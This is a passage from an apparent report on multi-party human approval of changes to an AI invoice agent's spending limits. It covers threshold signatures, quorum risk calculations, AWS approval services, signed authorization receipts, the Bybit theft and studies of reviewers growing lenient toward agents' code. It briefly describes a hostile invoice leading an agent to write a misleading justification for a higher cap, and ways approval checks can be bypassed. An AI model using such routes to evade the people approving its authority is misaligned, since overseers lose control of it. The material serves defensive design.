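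The list also needs protection on the computer where it is stored. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Federated Trust for Embodied Robot Capability Marketplaces*, describe a system in which robots install software only if publishers on a local list have signed it. That list is a folder of public keys, so anyone who can write to the folder can add a key and get their own software past the signature check. Qin and colleagues recommend logging every write to the folder and sending the log elsewhere. For the payment system, the firm could go further and accept a new approver's key only with a signed proposal like the one for the cap.

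Lost keys are a more likely problem than a plot to change the list of approvers. If the lawyer loses the phone that holds her key, the other four can approve a new key after at least one of them has met her in person. If the IT help desk can issue new keys over the phone, an attacker can get the three keys needed for a quorum by calling three times, without breaking any cryptography. Any approver should be able to suspend a stolen key immediately but not delete it, since otherwise one person could delete enough colleagues' keys to make a quorum impossible. If three approvers lose their keys at once, the remaining two can't approve replacements, so the firm needs another recovery method, such as sealed backup keys in different places. AESP regenerates its keys from one recovery phrase and a passphrase, which is convenient for an individual, but anyone who found both would have complete control.

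In an emergency, a firm may be unable to reach enough approvers to change an agent's permissions. If it must pay a 40,000-euro invoice tonight and can reach only two approvers, the simplest solution is for a member of staff to pay it by hand, which leaves the agent's cap unchanged. If the firm still wants an emergency procedure, often called "break-glass", it could let two approvers permit one payment to one supplier within the next hour, with a mandatory review the following day. This permission should expire automatically.

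### A list of signatures or one joint signature

In the 3-of-5 example, the proposal arrives with three separate signatures, each with its own public key, so the payment system can store proof that the finance director, the lawyer and the auditor approved the increase. A threshold signature replaces the three with a single signature that at least three of the five must help produce. On a blockchain, whoever holds the key controls the money, and *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (Algithami, 2026) describes threshold and multi-party signing as ways to reduce the danger of a single stolen key.

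The usual starting point is a method that Adi Shamir published in 1979 for splitting a secret number s among several people. For a 3-of-5 split, take a curve with random a and b,

f(x) = s + ax + bx²

and give the first person f(1), the second f(2) and so on. Three points determine such a curve, so any three people can find s, which is the value at x = 0. Two points fit some curve for every possible s, so two people learn nothing about it.

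A toy example uses remainders after division by 11. Let s be 7 and the curve 7 + 3x + 2x². The first three people receive 1, 10 and 1. To recover the secret, they multiply their shares by 3, −3 and 1, which are fixed numbers for this particular trio, and add the results:

3·1 − 3·10 + 1·1 = −26

Adding 33, a multiple of 11, gives 7. Real keys work the same way with numbers of more than 70 digits.

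To sign with Shamir's method, the three people have to bring the key together on one machine, and whoever controls that machine can then sign anything. FROST, a protocol by Chelsea Komlo and Ian Goldberg that became RFC 9591 in 2024, avoids this. In the first round, each signer commits to fresh random numbers. In the second, she multiplies her share by her fixed number and by a value computed from the message, adds her randomness and sends the result. The sum of the three results is a valid signature, and nobody has seen the whole key, provided the signers also created it jointly. If one machine created the key and handed out the shares, that machine once had the whole key.

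A recipient sees one signature and one public key and can't tell which three people signed, or even that more than one did. Banks and suppliers therefore don't need a new key when the firm changes its approvers, but the firm's own records also can't rely on the signature to show who set the agent's limits. The program that collects the three contributions can log the names, but an investigator then has to trust that log.

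Some schemes make it possible to identify the signers. In 2001, Silvio Micali, Kazuo Ohta and Leonid Reyzin proposed accountable-subgroup multisignatures, in which the signers produce one joint signature with a list of who took part, and anyone can verify the list. In 2022, Dan Boneh and Chelsea Komlo proposed threshold signatures with private accountability, which hide the signers from outsiders but let the holder of a tracing key identify them. The firm's auditor could hold that key and find out who gave an approval, while the bank would see only that the firm had approved.

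When an approver leaves, a firm that uses separate signatures only has to delete her key. With a threshold signature, the firm can issue new shares to the remaining approvers, but three people who kept their old shares could still sign. If the firm doubts that everyone deleted their old shares, it needs a new key.

Qin and colleagues chose separate signatures for their robots because they thought FROST's extra rounds of communication were not worthwhile. The case for separate signatures is stronger for the invoice agent. The firm changes the cap a few times a year, so the few hundred extra bytes they take up don't matter, and much of the reason for collecting signatures is to record who approved the change.

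### How much protection a quorum adds

Suppose each approver has a probability p of ending up under an attacker's control within a year, through a stolen key, a bribe or a successful deception. If these events are independent, the probability that the attacker controls at least k of n approvers is

P = Σ C(n, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to n

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i people out of n. For a 3-of-5 rule and p = 0.05, the terms are:

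- exactly three: 10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² = 0.001128
- exactly four: 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 = 0.000030
- all five: 0.05⁵ = 0.0000003

The total is 0.116 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for a single approver. The same formula gives the chance that enough approvers are available to sign. If each has a 90 per cent chance of being reachable, a quorum forms 99.1 per cent of the time.

The approvers probably aren't independent, however. They may all log in through the same identity provider, where one administrator can reset their accounts, or they may all rely on the same incorrect report about the agent's error rate. Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance of some such cause that misleads all five at once. The probability of failure becomes

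0.02 + 0.98 × 0.00116 = 0.0211

or about 2.1 per cent, which is eighteen times higher. The table applies the same assumptions to other rules. The inputs are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for approvers of this kind.

| Rule | Attacker gets enough signers, independent risks | With a 2% common cause | A quorum is available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-of-1 | 5% | 6.9% | 90% |
| 2-of-3 | 0.7% | 2.7% | 97.2% |
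| 3-of-3 | 0.01% | 2.0% | 72.9% |
| 3-of-5 | 0.12% | 2.1% | 99.1% |
| 4-of-5 | 0.003% | 2.0% | 91.9% |
| 5-of-5 | 0.00003% | 2.0% | 59.0% |

Once there is a common cause, requiring more signatures reduces the risk very little. Going from 3-of-5 to 5-of-5 lowers it from 2.1 to 2.0 per cent, and the firm can then approve a change only 59 per cent of the time. Halving the probability of the common cause to 1 per cent lowers the risk to 1.1 per cent without requiring more approvers to be available. The firm could do this by having the approvers check different things. The auditor might sample the agent's past payments while the head of procurement checks who controls the supplier list, with neither relying on the summary that came with the request.

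Enough signatures are also harder to get when one of the five makes the request. If the finance director asks for the increase herself, separation of duties leaves four people who can sign. By the same formula, at least three of them are available only 94.8 per cent of the time.

He and Yu (2026), in *Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure*, likewise warn that several automated approvers that share a data source or a blind spot provide less protection than their number suggests. Qin and colleagues use two real attacks on software updates to illustrate how such a common cause can arise, though they did not reconstruct either attack. In 2020, attackers broke into the build system of the software company SolarWinds, and a malicious update signed with the company's genuine key went to about 18,000 customers. Additional signers would have helped only if their evidence had come from outside that build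 system. In 2024, a maintainer of the compression tool XZ Utils, who had earned the project's trust over roughly two years, inserted a backdoor. A rule requiring two of three signers could have stopped him only if the second signer had read the code before signing.

### The robot marketplace test

Qin and colleagues also tested a quorum in software. Their system normally requires one trusted signature before a robot installs a package. They extended it to accept several and compared three rules: 1-of-1, 2-of-3 and 3-of-3. A hospital, for example, might want the manufacturer, the regulator and its own staff all to sign. For each rule, they ran 1,000 trials of each of five attacks, for a total of 15,000 trials:

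- an unknown publisher signs a malicious package
- someone alters a package in transit
- someone forges a trusted publisher's signature
- a publisher whose key the operator has removed continues to publish
- someone presents an old version with a known vulnerability

Under each of the three rules, the system stopped every attempt at the first four attacks and 97.6 per cent of the attempts to install an old version. This is to be expected, because the number of signers required does not affect whether any of the five attacks succeeds. For example, a stranger's key is rejected because it is not on the list, whether the rule requires one signature or three.

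A quorum is useful when a trusted signer turns malicious. The threat model includes this case, and a system with a quorum is supposed to withstand an attacker who controls one of the signers. Qin and colleagues argue that the attacker would still have to forge the missing signatures. Their argument is sound, but none of the trials simulated such an attack. The threat model excludes cases where all the trusted publishers are malicious, someone manipulates an AI model with a prompt, or an attacker controls the robot's operating system.

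The published rule for accepting a package counts valid signatures from trusted keys but doesn't require the keys to be different, so a literal implementation might accept one publisher's signature copied three times. Step 7 of the cap procedure therefore counts different people. A manager with keys on both her laptop and phone should also count once.

The attack with an old version most resembles reusing the December approval of the 50,000-euro cap. The old package has a genuine signature, so checking signatures doesn't stop it. The system stopped none of these attempts without a rule on minimum versions, and a few still got through with the rule. In the researchers' main test, all of those that got through had version labels with stray spaces or suffixes that the software misread. Requiring policy versions to be whole numbers would avoid this mistake.

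In the test, checking 1,000 packages took 2.46 times as long with three signatures as with one, and the signature file grew from 457 to 1,200 bytes. With one signature, the whole batch took less than a tenth of a second. For a firm that changes a cap a few times a year, the extra computing time is therefore negligible, and the main burden is the approvers' time. It isn't clear how finished the feature is, since the paper that reports these measurements also lists packages with several signers as future work.

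### Joint approval in HDP and Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure

The Human Delegation Provenance protocol (HDP) is meant to let anyone check that a person authorised what an agent did, even after several agents have passed the task along. *HDP* (Dalugoda, 2026) describes a signed token that records the person, the permitted task and each agent that handled it. Developers can download version 0.1 as a software kit.

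In this version, two people approve something jointly by issuing tokens in turn. The finance director issues the first token, and the lawyer issues a second that refers to it. The recipient verifies both tokens, the reference and a shared session number. Three managers could form a longer chain in the same way. But the standard checks don't include a minimum number of people, so the payment system would need its own rule that a higher cap requires tokens from three different managers. It would also have to check that the names on the tokens differ, because a person renewing her own earlier token uses the same reference field.

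Dalugoda plans to add threshold signatures in version 0.2 of HDP, so that any M of N people can give approval at the same time. That version is also supposed to give each agent its own key. For now, the issuer uses its own key to sign every agent's entry, so an entry proves that the issuer recorded a step but not that the named agent took it. HDP also leaves enforcement to other software. A token might record that three managers allowed payments of up to 50,000 euros, but the agent could still pay 80,000 if no other software stopped it.

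A prototype by He and Yu, about 4,500 lines of code, sits between agents and a firm's cloud systems. When an agent proposes a risky action, the prototype records the action, the circumstances, the applicable policy and the maximum authority an approval could give. Seven evaluators examine this record and sign their verdicts, each under its own name. If enough of them approve, the agent receives a credential for that one action, typically valid for a few minutes.

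Low-risk actions need three approvals and high-risk actions need four, from at least three different kinds of evaluator. For protected systems, some evaluators also have a veto. Six of the seven evaluators are programs that check things like policy, dependencies and predicted effects. The seventh passes the question to a human. Unless the firm's rules require a person's agreement, four programs can approve a high-risk action on their own. This suits decisions that must be made in a fraction of a second, but a firm that wants identifiable people to answer for a new cap would have to require human approval.

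He and Yu tested the prototype on 10,000 artificial requests, of which 2,400 were unsafe. It blocked or escalated all the unsafe ones, while a simpler system that only checked the policy let 336 through. When they replaced the quorum with a single evaluator, 61 of 200 cases with faulty evaluator output would have gone ahead. This is better evidence for a quorum than the robot trials, because here some of the approvers failed. But He and Yu designed both the failures and the rules that caught them, and they caution that the results don't show how the system would perform outside a controlled setting.

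The test also included 2,000 emergency requests. The emergency procedure may change how many approvals an action needs, but it still requires the record, the narrow credential and the later review. Emergency credentials typically lasted two minutes, compared with five for destructive actions.

He and Yu list privilege changes among the operations that the prototype controls, but the 10,000 requests were to shut down resources, change the configuration of live systems and handle emergencies. None was about giving an agent more authority, so the test doesn't show how the evaluators would judge a request to raise the invoice agent's cap.

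## Who keeps the record of an approval: AWS multi-party approval and signed receipts

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, already offers a commercial multi-party approval service that holds certain requests until a quorum of approvers agrees. The approvers vote on a web page, and AWS counts and records the votes. In the 3-of-5 procedure for raising the invoice agent's cap, by contrast, each approver signed with her own key. An auditor checking who approved a request therefore has to trust different parties in the two cases.

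### From the request to the vote

A firm first sets up an approval team of at least three people and chooses how many must agree, with a minimum of two. The team becomes active once everyone invited has accepted. Suppose the firm has a 3-of-5 team to protect its backups. AWS's *How Multi-party approval works* describes roughly this sequence:

1. A person or program asks for access to the backups. AWS checks that the requester has the ordinary permission to do this.
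2. AWS holds the request and emails the approvers.
3. Each approver signs in to a separate portal through IAM Identity Center, AWS's service for employee logins. She sees who made the request, what they want, when they asked, from which account, and any comment.
4. She approves or rejects it. If she doesn't respond within 24 hours, AWS counts that as a rejection.
5. After the third approval, AWS carries out the operation automatically, using the requester's permissions.

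The requester must still have the ordinary permission at step 5, so a vote can't give anyone rights they lack. AWS's *Terms and concepts for Multi-party approval* doesn't bar a requester from also being an approver, but the minimum of two approvals prevents anyone from approving a request alone.

In February, AWS (2026) began to require a six-digit code with every vote. AWS emails the code to the approver, and it expires after ten minutes. Without the code, an Identity Center administrator could reset approvers' credentials and vote in their place, so one person could defeat a quorum of any size. The code helps less if the same administrator can also read the approvers' email.

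### What the service can protect

The AWS service can't require approval for a change to an agent's permissions. AWS decides which operations the service covers, and AWS's *What is Multi-party approval?* lists seven, from two products.

Four of these operations belong to AWS Backup. If attackers take over the firm's main account, someone can request the backups from a clean account, and the approval team decides whether to grant access. The team also votes on revoking that access, on attaching an approval team to a backup vault, and on detaching one. If detaching didn't require a vote, an attacker could detach the team and then open the vault.

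The other three operations belong to Payment Cryptography, which manages keys for payment systems. The team can control importing a root certificate, which determines whose keys the service will trust, and attaching or detaching the team itself. AWS (2026) announced this protection on 30 April. None of these operations sets payment limits.

A firm can't add "raise the invoice agent's cap" to the list or use the service to control edits to an agent's role in AWS. Other providers cover different operations. The data platform Snowflake released a feature of the same name in August, and Kawabata (2026) tested it on changes to network policy. These are closer to boundary changes, but they still don't change an agent's spending limit.

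### Changing the approval team

An AWS administrator who wants to add an approver or lower the threshold must submit a draft, which the existing team has 24 hours to approve. New invitees then have another 24 hours to accept. If any of them declines or doesn't answer, the whole update fails, according to AWS's *Update an approval team*. The existing team continues to work while the update is pending. A team must also approve its own deletion.

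This protects the rule from a lone administrator, but AWS doesn't describe a higher threshold for changing the team, so three corrupt approvers in a 3-of-5 team could presumably vote out the other two.

An approval team can also fail because its members stop responding. AWS classifies an approver as inactive after two or more sessions without a response. Since March, administrators have been able to run test approvals to find inactive approvers before an emergency, according to AWS's *Multi-party approval now supports approval team baselining* (2026).

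### A vote in AWS's records

For each request, AWS records the operation, the requester's comments, how and when each approver responded, and the outcome. The portal shows this history for up to one month. CloudTrail, AWS's general activity log, also records calls to the service, including who made each call, when, and from which IP address.

The approver signs in, clicks and types a code, but AWS doesn't describe her signing anything with her own key. (AWS's *UpdateApprovalTeam* reference lists an action for synchronising MFA devices, used as a second login step, but doesn't explain what the action is for.) The auditor therefore has to trust AWS to identify the voters, count their votes and preserve the record, and would still have to if AWS signed the log.

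I think this is acceptable for the firm's own backups, because the firm already trusts AWS to store them. The record would be weaker evidence in a dispute with AWS or with a supplier that has no access to the firm's AWS account.

### Personal keys in hardware modules

AWS uses personal signatures in a different product, CloudHSM. A hardware security module (HSM) is a device that stores cryptographic keys and uses them internally, so other computers never need access to them. In CloudHSM, an administrator registers a public key and approves requests by signing with the matching private key. The HSMs verify the signature themselves.

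Firms can require such a quorum to create or delete users, change passwords, change the quorum settings, or use an individual key in certain ways, such as for signing. Lowering the quorum then requires a quorum too, but AWS notes that this is true only if the firm has set the minimum for that operation above one.

These signatures are stronger evidence of who approved than a recorded vote, but may be less specific about what they approved. In an older CloudHSM tool, an administrator obtains a token that names her and a class of operations, such as user management, and others then approve the token. Their approval lets her manage users without specifying which account she may create. The equivalent for the invoice agent would be permission for the head of accounts to edit its limits, without mentioning 50,000 euros.

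Hardware quorums don't always use personal signatures. *MofN Secret Sharing (quorum or multi-person access control)* describes how Thales' Luna modules store the secrets for administrative roles on physical keys, which people present to a PIN entry device. This shows that enough keys were present, but doesn't by itself leave a signature from each person. In its documentation on quorum policies, Thales also warns that an administrator could maliciously change the number of voters.

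### A receipt for one exact change

In *Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions*, Schrock (2026), who works for the company EMILIA Protocol, objects that most human approvals are clicks recorded in a database that the approval software's operator can alter. Schrock proposes combining personal keys with approval of one exact action to produce a receipt that an outsider can check without asking the operator.

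The main example is an agent that proposes a bank transfer of 2.4 million dollars, which needs two approvals. A firm could describe raising the invoice agent's cap in the same format, with the payment system as the target and the old and new caps as parameters. Under a 3-of-5 rule, most steps would match the earlier procedure, with these additions:

- The payment system issues a random number for each round of approval.
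- The approval software prepares a separate statement for each of the five approvers. Besides the hash of the change, a nonce and a deadline, it contains the round number, the requester, the payment system's address and a hash of the firm's approval policy.
- An approver's phone or security key signs the hash of her statement only after she gives her fingerprint or PIN.
- Once the payment system has raised the cap, the software assembles the change, statements and signatures into a receipt and enters it in a log.

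The round number prevents signatures on separate requests from being combined, which the earlier 3-of-5 procedure doesn't address. Suppose the head of accounts submits the same increase twice in one afternoon. The finance director and the lawyer sign the first request, then learn of several mismatched invoices and refuse the second. The auditor, who hasn't heard about the invoices, signs the second. Without a round number, somebody could combine the three signatures into a quorum, even though neither request received three. The payment system issues the number because a dishonest approval service could otherwise reuse an old one.

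Approvers also sign their refusals, so the auditor could later prove that the lawyer refused the second request. AWS's service counts both a no vote and a failure to respond as rejections, although it records the responses it receives.

Schrock allows older systems in which the operator holds the approvers' keys and signs for them, but requires receipts from these systems to carry a label. A recipient should treat such a receipt as the operator's claim that someone approved. AWS's record of a vote is similar evidence, although it has no signature.

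### Checking a receipt without the operator

An auditor needs a reliable list of the approvers' public keys. Schrock calls this the approver directory and requires the firm to sign it with its own key. If the approval software's operator could sign the directory alone, it could add its own key under the lawyer's name and produce a signature that would verify as the lawyer's. The firm may let the operator run the directory, but then one of the firm's administrators, or a quorum of existing approvers, must sign every new entry.

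The receipt also contains proof that it is in the log. The log is a Merkle tree, a structure that combines many hashes into one. With four receipts whose hashes are h₁ to h₄, and with H as the hash function, the simplified calculation is:

- a = H(h₁, h₂)
- b = H(h₃, h₄)
- root = H(a, b)

The log's operator signs the root. To check that the third receipt is in the log, an auditor needs only h₄ and a in addition to the receipt and the signed root. The auditor computes h₃ from the receipt, combines it with h₄ to get b, then combines a and b and compares the result with the signed root. If even one character of the receipt has changed, the two will differ. The proof stays short as the log grows. For a log with 90,210 entries, the size in Schrock's example, it needs at most 17 hashes.

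The auditor can check the approval offline if she has the receipt and trusted copies of the log's public key and the directory's root. She recomputes the hashes, verifies the signatures, checks the dates, and confirms that enough different approvers signed and that none of them was the requester. A supplier could do the same without an account at the firm.

An offline check of the receipt can't show whether the firm revoked the lawyer's key an hour after the change, or whether a second payment system, with its own record of used approvals, accepted the same approval. Preventing reuse therefore requires an online record that all the relevant systems share. The log's operator could also show the auditor one signed tree and the firm another, so outside witnesses have to compare the roots.

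In August, Schrock added the problem of stolen keys to the draft. A thief who gets the lawyer's key in March can sign a statement backdated to December, and the signature won't show when it was made. The auditor needs independent evidence of the order of events, such as a log root that an outside witness had accepted in December. If she doesn't have it, Schrock requires the verdict to be "indeterminate".

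| | AWS multi-party approval | CloudHSM quorum | Schrock's receipt |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the approver does | Votes in a portal with an emailed code | Signs with her own private key | Signs with her own key, preferably on a device that checks her fingerprint or PIN |
| What she approves | One request on AWS's list | In the older tool, a class of operations for one administrator | One action with exact details |
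| Who could fake her approval | AWS, or someone who controls her login and email | Someone with her private key | Someone with her key, or with control of the directory |

### What the formal models check

Schrock's draft comes with formal models, which are simplified mathematical versions of the protocol that software can search for violations. In these models, nobody can reuse an approval, approve their own request, skip the approval step or act on an incomplete quorum. One model combines two approvals with revocation, single use and execution, and satisfies ten stated requirements. Researchers usually test such a model by removing a safeguard and checking whether it fails. The software found a replay attack when the model lacked the single-use rule, and an attack that used outdated information when it lacked an exact check of the registry of authority.

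The models assume that nobody can forge a signature. They don't cover collusion between approvers, the approver directory, the log's signed roots or how a security key receives the hash, and they don't prove that the software reads amounts correctly. One model fixes the quorum at two out of two, so its result doesn't automatically apply to a quorum of three out of five.

Another model shows that no human can fill two approver slots, but Schrock concedes that the protocol can't stop one person from controlling two enrolled identities. The guarantee therefore depends on the firm's staff registering each person only once, which the proof doesn't cover.

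The published software also lacks parts of the design, including an important defence against a dishonest operator. It doesn't yet downgrade receipts whose directory only the operator has signed. The proofs are evidence that the rules are consistent with each other, but they don't show that a particular firm's installation follows those rules.

### One author's draft

Anybody can submit an Internet-Draft to the IETF. In August, the IETF's tracker listed Schrock's draft as an individual submission with no working group. The "Standards Track" heading on the August versions reflects the author's intention, not a decision by the IETF. A firm can experiment with the format but can't expect suppliers or auditors to support it.

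The draft went from version 00 to version 12 between June and mid-August. In the first version, Schrock claimed to bind "a named, accountable human approver" to an action, but by July he claimed only to bind an enrolled key. The later wording is more accurate because a receipt can't prove who was holding the phone.

Schrock reports one outside implementation, a Rust program that verifies receipts. It passed 164 test cases on 11 July, but those tests predate the current versions, and the record of the result comes from Schrock's company. The company's own three verifiers agree, but this is weaker evidence because they share a repository. The procedure for checking approvals before an action, added in August, has one verifier and 27 test cases, all from the same project. None of this is evidence of use in a firm.

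*Delegation Receipt Protocol for AI Agent Authorization* (Nelson, 2026) proposes a receipt for the limits on what an agent may do, instead of for a single action. Before the agent starts, the user signs its scope, its time window and hashes of its instructions, and the signed text goes into a log. This fits the 50,000-euro cap more directly. However, the user's key is the only signing authority over the record, so a firm would have to add joint approval.

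### What a receipt leaves open

If the lawyer's screen shows a cap of 5,000 euros while her device signs a change to 50,000, the receipt will still be valid. Schrock calls this the protocol's gravest risk and requires the signing software to build the display from the same data that it hashes. For high-value changes, the amount should also appear on a second screen that the approval service doesn't control. An optional hash of the displayed text can help an auditor detect a mismatch, but it can't prove that the screen showed that text.

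Even an accurate display doesn't show that the lawyer read or understood the request. An agent may include a reason of up to 280 characters, such as "invoices are piling up", and her signature covers that text. A hostile invoice could have caused the agent to write that reason, so Schrock requires the software to label it as unverified and forbids policies from relaxing the approval rules because of it.

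A receipt also doesn't show whether other changes were made without one. Schrock distinguishes three arrangements. In the strongest, the payment system itself blocks any increase in the cap that lacks valid approvals. In the second, a program between the agent and the payment system checks the approvals, and someone who controls that program can bypass the check. In the weakest, the firm produces receipts for auditors, but nothing enforces them.

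An auditor who receives twelve valid receipts still has to obtain the payment system's own history of cap changes and compare it with the receipts. If the history contains thirteen increases, one took effect without a receipt. If a database administrator can edit both the cap and the history, the numbers may match even though someone bypassed the approval step.

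## Whether approvers know what they are approving: the Bybit theft and studies of reviewers

Schrock's most serious worry about approval receipts is that a screen could show one change while the device signs another. Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange in Dubai, lost about 1.5 billion dollars this way. On 21 February 2025, its executives approved what looked like a routine transfer between two of the company's own accounts. Enough of them signed, and their signatures were valid, but the transaction they signed gave thieves control of one of the accounts. No AI agent took part, so the case shows how multi-party approval can fail when all the approvers are people.

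### Three valid signatures

Bybit kept the money as ether, a cryptocurrency, in a cold wallet, an account whose keys stay offline. A small program on the blockchain controlled the wallet and acted only on requests that at least three authorised people had signed. A supplier called Safe provided the program and ran the web page where the signers viewed each request.

Ben Zhou, Bybit's chief executive, was at home in Singapore that night. He and two other executives had to sign the transfer, according to *A $1.5 billion hack* (2025), a New York Times report reprinted in the Oman Observer. Half an hour after he signed, the chief financial officer called to tell him all the ether was gone. The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) attributes the theft to North Korean hackers.

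The hackers had apparently taken over the computer of a developer at Safe and planted code aimed at Bybit's signers, according to findings by the security firm Sygnia quoted in The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine*. Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025) explain in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* that Safe's web page worked normally except when Bybit was about to move funds from this wallet. The page then sent the signing device a different request from the one the signer had reviewed, so the hackers didn't need to steal a signer's key.

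The substituted request replaced the program that controlled the wallet with one the hackers had written, which let them take everything without further signatures from Bybit. The request transferred no money, so a rule requiring more signatures for large amounts would not have stopped it. The executives believed they were approving one payment, but they signed the equivalent of a boundary change that removed every limit. Safe's program required the same number of signatures for that change as for a payment.

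Rivas and colleagues infer that the web page showed all the signers the intended transfer, which matches Zhou's account. In a livestream two hours after the theft, summarised in CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis*, he said that everyone had seen the correct address, that he had signed last, and that he hadn't checked the transaction on his Ledger, the device that held his key. He also complained that a transfer of this kind doesn't clearly show the destination and that "it shows a lot of code", as American Banker quotes him.

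Rivas and colleagues displayed the intended and the substituted request side by side to see what a more careful signer might have noticed. The two requests differed in a few fields, including a long string of data and a number for the type of operation, but nothing stated in plain words what either request would do. Even the unusual operation number might not have alarmed anyone, because Bybit had signed a legitimate request of the same type in January.

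All three signers relied on one web page, so a break-in at one supplier was enough to deceive them all. A common cause of this kind accounted for most of the risk in the earlier 3-of-5 calculation. Two more signers using the same page would probably have been deceived and signed as well.

### A second view of the request

Trail of Bits' *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) recommends that signers check each request on a separate, secure computer. A program there would compute the request's hash, and the signer would compare it, character by character, with the hash on the signing device. At Bybit, the two hashes should have differed, since one would have come from the intended transfer and the other from the substitute. But the separate computer needs its own reliable copy of the intended request. If its copy came from a compromised source, the program might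 compute the substitute's hash, which would match the one on the signing device.

Trail of Bits, a security firm, published this analysis four days after the theft and cautioned that parts of it were extrapolation. For example, it described the signers' devices as compromised, whereas Sygnia traced the attack to Safe. The recommendation holds either way, because it doesn't depend on which part of the display the attackers controlled.

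The executives could have checked the transaction more easily on a more readable signing device. Rivas and colleagues argue that Bybit should have used a simpler wallet program that could only make transfers. The device could then have displayed an amount and a recipient, and the wallet would have had no function for replacing its own program. EIP-712, the standard for signing structured data that AESP also uses, was not enough here because it can label the outer fields of a request but can't translate an instruction nested inside one of them.

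Rivas and colleagues also suggest an internal service that checks every transaction against fixed policies. A policy that allowed only transfers to Bybit's own listed wallets would have blocked the substituted transaction, whatever the signers saw. But the check has to happen before the last person signs, or in the wallet program itself. At Bybit, the hackers collected the signatures on the transaction and submitted it to the blockchain themselves, and the wallet program accepted it because three signatures were enough.

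Safe has since changed its service to reject a request whose signature doesn't match its contents. Rivas and colleagues tested the service and confirmed this. The change closes that gap, but hackers who control the web page can still change what it shows signers.

The 3-of-5 procedure for the invoice agent could fail in the same way if all five approvers' devices load their software from one supplier's website. The second screen that Schrock wants could show how the payment system interprets the proposal, since that system will enforce the new policy.

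The firm could also add a delay, which Trail of Bits recommends for large movements of funds. After the third signature, the payment system would send all five approvers the policy it is about to apply, then wait 24 hours before raising the cap. Any one of them could cancel the change. The attacker would then have to deceive the approvers through two separate systems and keep them deceived for a day.

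Nobody has tested these measures on a group of signers. The case for them comes from reconstructing one theft, and it is easy to see in hindsight which check would have caught it.

### Approval rates for code written by agents

Zhou's remark about the check he skipped raises a different problem. A correct display does not help an approver who has stopped looking at it. The best data on this come from software development. A pull request is a proposed change to a program's code, which a reviewer can approve, send back for changes or comment on. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied whether people become more lenient as they review more pull requests from AI agents.

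Yu and colleagues used public GitHub records covering about seven months of 2025, and selected 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from agents. These people submitted 11,429 reviews in total, with a median of 17 each. The researchers divided each person's reviews at the midpoint in time. Approvals rose from 30.1 per cent of reviews in the first half to 36.8 per cent in the second. Most of the other reviews were comments without a verdict.

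The increase is larger when each reviewer's first tenth of reviews is compared with their last. Approvals rose from 27.9 to 42.4 per cent of reviews, and requests for changes fell from 11.2 to 5.6 per cent.

| Agent | Repeat reviewers | Early approval rate | Change in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | 241 | 28.1% | +9.1 | +5.8 to +12.3 |
| Devin | 95 | 33.0% | +3.8 | −0.8 to +8.3 |
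| OpenAI Codex | 51 | 35.5% | +1.8 | −6.4 to +9.6 |
| Cursor | 18 | 39.8% | −1.4 | −14.8 to +10.3 |

Only the increase for Copilot is clearly distinguishable from zero. Of all 400 reviewers, 52 per cent became more approving, 28 per cent became less approving and 20 per cent did not change. Yu and colleagues report that 65 per cent moved towards approval, but that is a share of only the reviewers whose approval rate changed by at least five points.

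### Habituation or earned trust

Rising approval would be reasonable if the agents' code had improved. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they have no measure of its quality and that the agents received updates during the period. They still favour habituation as the explanation, meaning that reviewers inspect less after many uneventful approvals. Their main evidence is that comments on specific lines of code fell by 22 per cent, from an average of 1.01 per review in reviewers' first tenth of reviews to 0.79 in their last. The reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most. Yu and colleagues argue that reviewers who had simply learned to trust the agents would have approved more but inspected as thoroughly as before.

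The number of comments depends on the faults in the code as well as the reviewer's effort, which weakens this argument. Suppose a reviewer reads every line with the same care, and leaves two comments on each flawed pull request and none on clean ones. If the share of flawed pull requests falls from 50 to 39 per cent, her average falls from 1.0 comment to 0.78, which is also a drop of 22 per cent, and she approves more often. The reviewers whose agents improved most would show the largest changes in both comments and approvals. We would therefore expect the same pattern in the comments under either explanation.

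Agents can improve substantially within months. On the benchmark of long coding projects in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, completed 39 per cent of the projects, and Claude Opus 5.5, released that September, completed 67 per cent. Those models are newer than the ones in the GitHub records, so the results don't show how much the 2025 agents improved, but they make it risky to assume that quality stayed the same for seven months.

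Yu and colleagues also compared the agents' pull requests with ones written by people in the same repositories. In January, reviewers approved agents' work 30.7 per cent of the time and people's work 37.8 per cent of the time. By June, they approved agents' work about ten points more often than people's. This is good evidence that reviewers hadn't become more lenient towards everyone. It isn't evidence against earned trust, because approval would also rise for agents alone if their code had improved. Nor is the finding that the pull requests didn't get smaller, since a 200-line change can be good or bad.

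Approval seemed to follow the number of reviews a person had done rather than the date, which is the strongest evidence that the reviewers changed. If new versions of the agents were the cause, the date should matter more. However, a reviewer's count rises over time, and 17 reviews are very few for separating the two effects. Experience could also matter for a harmless reason, since people who assign work to an agent may learn which tasks it does well and stop giving it the others.

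The median time from the opening of a pull request to its review also rose, from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. Yu and colleagues suggest that requests waited longer in a queue and were inspected for less time, but nobody recorded how long reviewers spent reading.

Habituation remains plausible, and a firm would be unwise to ignore it, but these data don't establish it. Researchers could test for it directly by giving the same reviewers code with known faults early and late in the period and counting how many faults they caught each time. Any habituation would affect the invoice agent's two kinds of approval differently. A clerk who checks thirty large invoices a day works much like the GitHub reviewers, whereas the five people who vote on the cap do so a few times a year.

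### Watching an agent and missing its mistakes

People can also miss errors the first time they use an agent. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues had twelve employees of a large technology firm use Magentic-UI, an agent that carries out tasks in a web browser. It displays its plan, each step it takes and screenshots, and asks for permission before actions that can't be undone. The participants knew about agents but had not used this one. They ran three tasks at once and could correct the agent at any time.

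| Task | Attempts with a wrong result | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
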